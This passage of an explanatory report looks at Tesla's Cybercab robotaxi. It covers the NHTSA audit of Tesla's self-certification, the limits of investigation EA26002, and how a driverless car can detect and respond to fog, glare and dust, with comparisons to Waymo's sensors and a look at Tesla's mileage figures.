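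In October, every new Cybercab was still going into Tesla's own robotaxi fleet, according to Potter's *Tesla Will Sell Cybercabs By The End Of 2026*. Tesla has since put the car on sale for $29,990, with first deliveries planned for December. Buyers must also pay $299 a month for an "Autonomy Subscription" (Klender, 2026, *Tesla Cybercab goes on sale for $29,990, slated for December deliveries*).

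In mid-September the Cybercab could not use highways in Austin, and a rider said a 10-minute trip had become a 70-minute detour, according to Lambert's *Tesla Cybercab turns 10-minute Austin trip into 70-minute detour* (2026). Staying off highways keeps speeds down, which makes it easier to stop in poor visibility. Tesla also runs robotaxis in three Florida cities and in Houston, where it had 34 cars in October, according to Lambert's *Tesla makes another joke of its Robotaxi geofence expansion* (2026).

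### Federal standards written for drivers

A manufacturer whose car does not meet the federal standards can ask NHTSA for a temporary exemption. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, has one for its car without manual controls. The exemption allows Zoox to deploy up to 2,500 vehicles a year for two years, according to NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation*.

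Zoox certified its own car in 2022 instead of applying for an exemption, but NHTSA questioned the certification, and the two were deadlocked for about two years before Zoox agreed to apply, Axios reported. NHTSA approved the exemption in July 2026, according to Stan's *Tesla self-certified the Cybercab. NHTSA is now investigating* (2026).

Tesla has certified that the Cybercab meets all applicable standards, an approach that Zoox gave up. The Cybercab therefore needs no exemption and faces no limit on the number of cars. An exemption would limit Tesla to 2,500 cars, about 2% of the factory's annual capacity. Congress is considering a bill, the SELF DRIVE Act of 2026, that would raise that limit to 90,000, according to Tesla North's *Tesla Found a Way to Mass Produce Its Robotaxi* (2026).

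Whether the Cybercab meets federal safety standards depends largely on which standards are "applicable." The federal brake standard requires brakes to be "activated by means of a foot control," as Rivers (2026) pointed out in *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards*. Tesla will probably argue that such rules were never meant for a car that does all the driving itself, according to Lambert's *NHTSA orders Tesla to prove its Cybercab is legal to sell* (2026).

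NHTSA opened an audit of the certification on the day the service began. A week later it sent Tesla a Special Order with 21 requests, which the company had to answer under oath. Among other things, NHTSA asked which standards Tesla considers inapplicable and whether it used temporary controls to certify the car. Lambert's *First look at Tesla Cybercab's steering* (2026) reports that a pre-production Cybercab seen in Berkeley, California, had a Cybertruck steering wheel bolted on. The sighting shows that Tesla can fit temporary controls, but not that it used them for certification.

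Tesla asked for eight more weeks to answer and got until October 30. Rivers reported that Tesla's public reply is one sentence claiming that the entire file is confidential. Lars Moravy, Tesla's head of vehicle engineering, had earlier said that the company had been "open and honest" with NHTSA for years about its plans for the car.

NHTSA is working on eight changes to its standards, including those for brake pedals, windshield wipers and mirrors, which could make the dispute moot. When it announced the audit, however, it said the existing standards remain in force until it finishes those changes. If NHTSA decides that the Cybercab fails an existing standard, it can generally seek a recall without proving an unreasonable risk, which it must prove for a defect. If the failure were the missing brake pedal, Tesla could not fix it with a software update.

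The audit will not establish whether the Cybercab can handle glare or fog, because current standards do not test for that. NHTSA plans to develop the first performance standards for automated vehicles and is supporting a three-year, $5 million project to gather data for them. A federal test of how well a driverless car detects its surroundings may therefore be years away.

### Why EA26002 does not cover it

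In its July 2026 letter, NHTSA defined the system under investigation as all versions of FSD Beta and FSD (Supervised). It mentioned "FSD Unsupervised" only once, to describe a robotaxi account that Tesla linked to in a post. If a Cybercab hit a stopped truck in fog, the crash would therefore not be added to the count of nine.

A Model Y that Tesla has used as a robotaxi is under investigation if it ever ran FSD (Supervised) in the United States. But a crash falls within the investigation only if the supervised system was engaged in the 15 seconds beforehand, so a crash on the driverless software would fall outside it. To investigate such a crash, NHTSA would have to broaden EA26002 or open another investigation.

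Evidence from EA26002 could still help NHTSA judge the Cybercab if its cameras and degradation detector are similar to those in the cars under investigation. How much they share is not public. Failures in recent cars would be more relevant than a failure in a 2021 Model Y, which would be weak evidence about a car built in 2026 because its hardware is older.

### Stopping without a driver

The allegation in EA26002 concerns whether a supervised car recognizes poor visibility and warns its driver in time. A Cybercab has no driver to warn, so it must slow down until it can stop within the distance it can see, find a safe place to stop, or not set out at all. All three depend on the software recognizing the problem. If it doesn't, there is no driver who might notice the hazard.

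In May 2026, Tesla certified its robotaxi software as Level 4 under a new Texas law, according to Tesla North's *Tesla Just Certified Its Robotaxi as Level 4 Autonomous* (2026). Level 4 applies only to the conditions a system is designed for. If Tesla included fog in those conditions, the car must estimate how dense the fog is and choose a safe speed; otherwise, it must detect the fog and stop.

The highest safe speed is calculated with the stopping formula used for drivers, but with the software's reaction time in place of the driver's. The speeds in the table are based on an assumed half-second delay between the car classifying a stopped vehicle and starting to brake. Hard braking slows the car by 7 meters per second every second, and moderate braking slows it by 3.

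| Distance at which the software classifies a stopped vehicle | Highest speed with hard braking | Highest speed with moderate braking |
|---|---|---|
| 100 meters | 76 mph | 52 mph |
| 50 meters | 52 mph | 36 mph |
| 20 meters | 30 mph | 21 mph |
| 10 meters | 20 mph | 14 mph |

A robotaxi on city streets can therefore cope with much worse visibility than a car on a highway. At 35 mph, it could stop without braking hard for a vehicle that it classifies 50 meters away. At 20 meters, it could not stop in time even with hard braking, so it would have to slow down before visibility got that bad. It often has time to do so in fog, but may not in a dust cloud.

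Stopping also has risks. A car that stops in its lane can go unseen by the next driver, as the Toyota at Rimrock did. Pulling over is safer, but the car has to reach the roadside with impaired cameras. It could rely for a few seconds on a map and on camera images from before the view deteriorated, but neither would show a cyclist who had since moved into its path.

A remote assistant might help the car leave the road, but would have trouble with the same glare when watching video from the car's cameras. Police cannot get in and drive the car away either. Austin's emergency crews trained to handle Cybercabs before severe weather in the fall, according to Leh's *Austin first responders train to handle Tesla Cybercabs as severe weather approaches* (2026).

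False alarms also cause more trouble without a driver. If a driverless car pulled over needlessly every 100 minutes, the false-alarm rate in the earlier example, passengers would soon lose patience, and some of the stops would be dangerous. But failing to detect a poor view is also more dangerous without a driver, so Tesla needs a more accurate detector or a car that slows a little in doubtful cases.

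Fog is easiest to deal with before the trip. A company that runs its own fleet can check the forecast, keep cars parked, suspend service in part of a city, and route cars away from roads that head into a low sun. Private ownership makes this harder, because an owner may be far from home when fog forms and cannot drive the car manually.

### What is known about Tesla's service in poor visibility

Tesla already restricts its service because of what its cameras can see in the dark. In October it extended the Austin service by an hour, to 11 p.m. Musk said the main remaining problem was to avoid running over pets at night, such as "grey kittens on grey tarmac in the dark," according to Potter's *Elon Musk Says Gray Kittens Are Grounding Tesla Robotaxis At Night*.

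EA26002 does not cover darkness by itself, but a gray kitten on tarmac at night poses the same problem as a gray car in fog. Closing at night is a sensible response, and Tesla could do the same in fog. But it is hard to reconcile with Musk's 2025 statement that FSD "can operate in all conditions," although he was describing a system with a driver.

Much less is public about glare, fog and dust. NHTSA asked about them before the service began, but Tesla does not appear to have published any rules for when its cars slow down, stop or stay parked. Insurance Journal's *Tesla's Robotaxi Falls Short With Long Waits and Stalled Rides* (2026) describes stalled rides, but these could have many causes besides poor visibility. Tesla's crash reports are unlikely to provide more detail, because the company normally redacts the narratives.

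### Waymo's additional sensors

Waymo's robotaxis also have no driver, but if glare blinds a camera, their radar and lidar can still detect many of the objects ahead. A mismatch between the sensors' readings can also help the car detect the camera problem.

Waymo also uses its cars' sensors to measure the weather. In 2022 it said the cars could estimate fog density while driving. With that estimate, a car can slow down before it fails to detect something.

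Fog still causes problems for cars with the extra sensors. In April 2023, five driverless Waymo cars stopped on a San Francisco street in dense fog and blocked traffic. They had detected that they should not continue, an ability NHTSA suspects FSD lacks, but had not found a good place to wait. Stopping in the lane on a fast road could have caused a crash.

Dense fog can cut a lidar's range to a few car lengths, and water on a sensor can also weaken radar. *Robotaxis must improve sensor infrastructure to weather climate risk* (Leggett, 2026) calls extreme weather a material risk for robotaxi companies, not just for those that rely on cameras.

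Waymo's cars have more ways to detect a bad view and more information to use when pulling over. That is a good reason to expect them to do better than a camera-only car in glare and fog, but it isn't proof. A fair comparison would need both companies' crashes, stops and miles in the same conditions, and neither company appears to publish these figures.

### Tesla's case for the Cybercab

Tesla says newer hardware and software have overcome the cameras' limits. Musk says photon counting lets a car drive almost straight at the sun, and Moravy says newer vehicles have new cameras. The Cybercab probably has both, since Tesla only began building it in 2026. Musk has also rejected lidar, which he once called "a fool's errand," according to Potter.

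Photon counting is more likely to help with moderate glare than with fog or dust. Tesla has not published tests of the Cybercab in any of these conditions, and the data it gave NHTSA on photon counting are confidential.

Tesla publishes its robotaxi mileage. By the end of September, the robotaxis had driven nearly 2 million miles without a driver, an eightfold increase in one quarter, according to Tencent News. That is too few miles to show how safe they are. Teslas driven manually with active safety features have a major collision about once every 2.2 million miles. At that rate, the robotaxis would be expected to have had about one major collision, with about a 40% chance of having had none.

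The mileage is even less informative about poor visibility. If 1% of it were in glare, fog or dust, that would be about 20,000 miles, little more than a typical American driver covers in a year and a half. The share could be even lower if Tesla keeps its cars parked in bad weather. Parking them would be good for safety, but then the mileage wouldn't show whether a Cybercab recognizes fog that forms during a trip.
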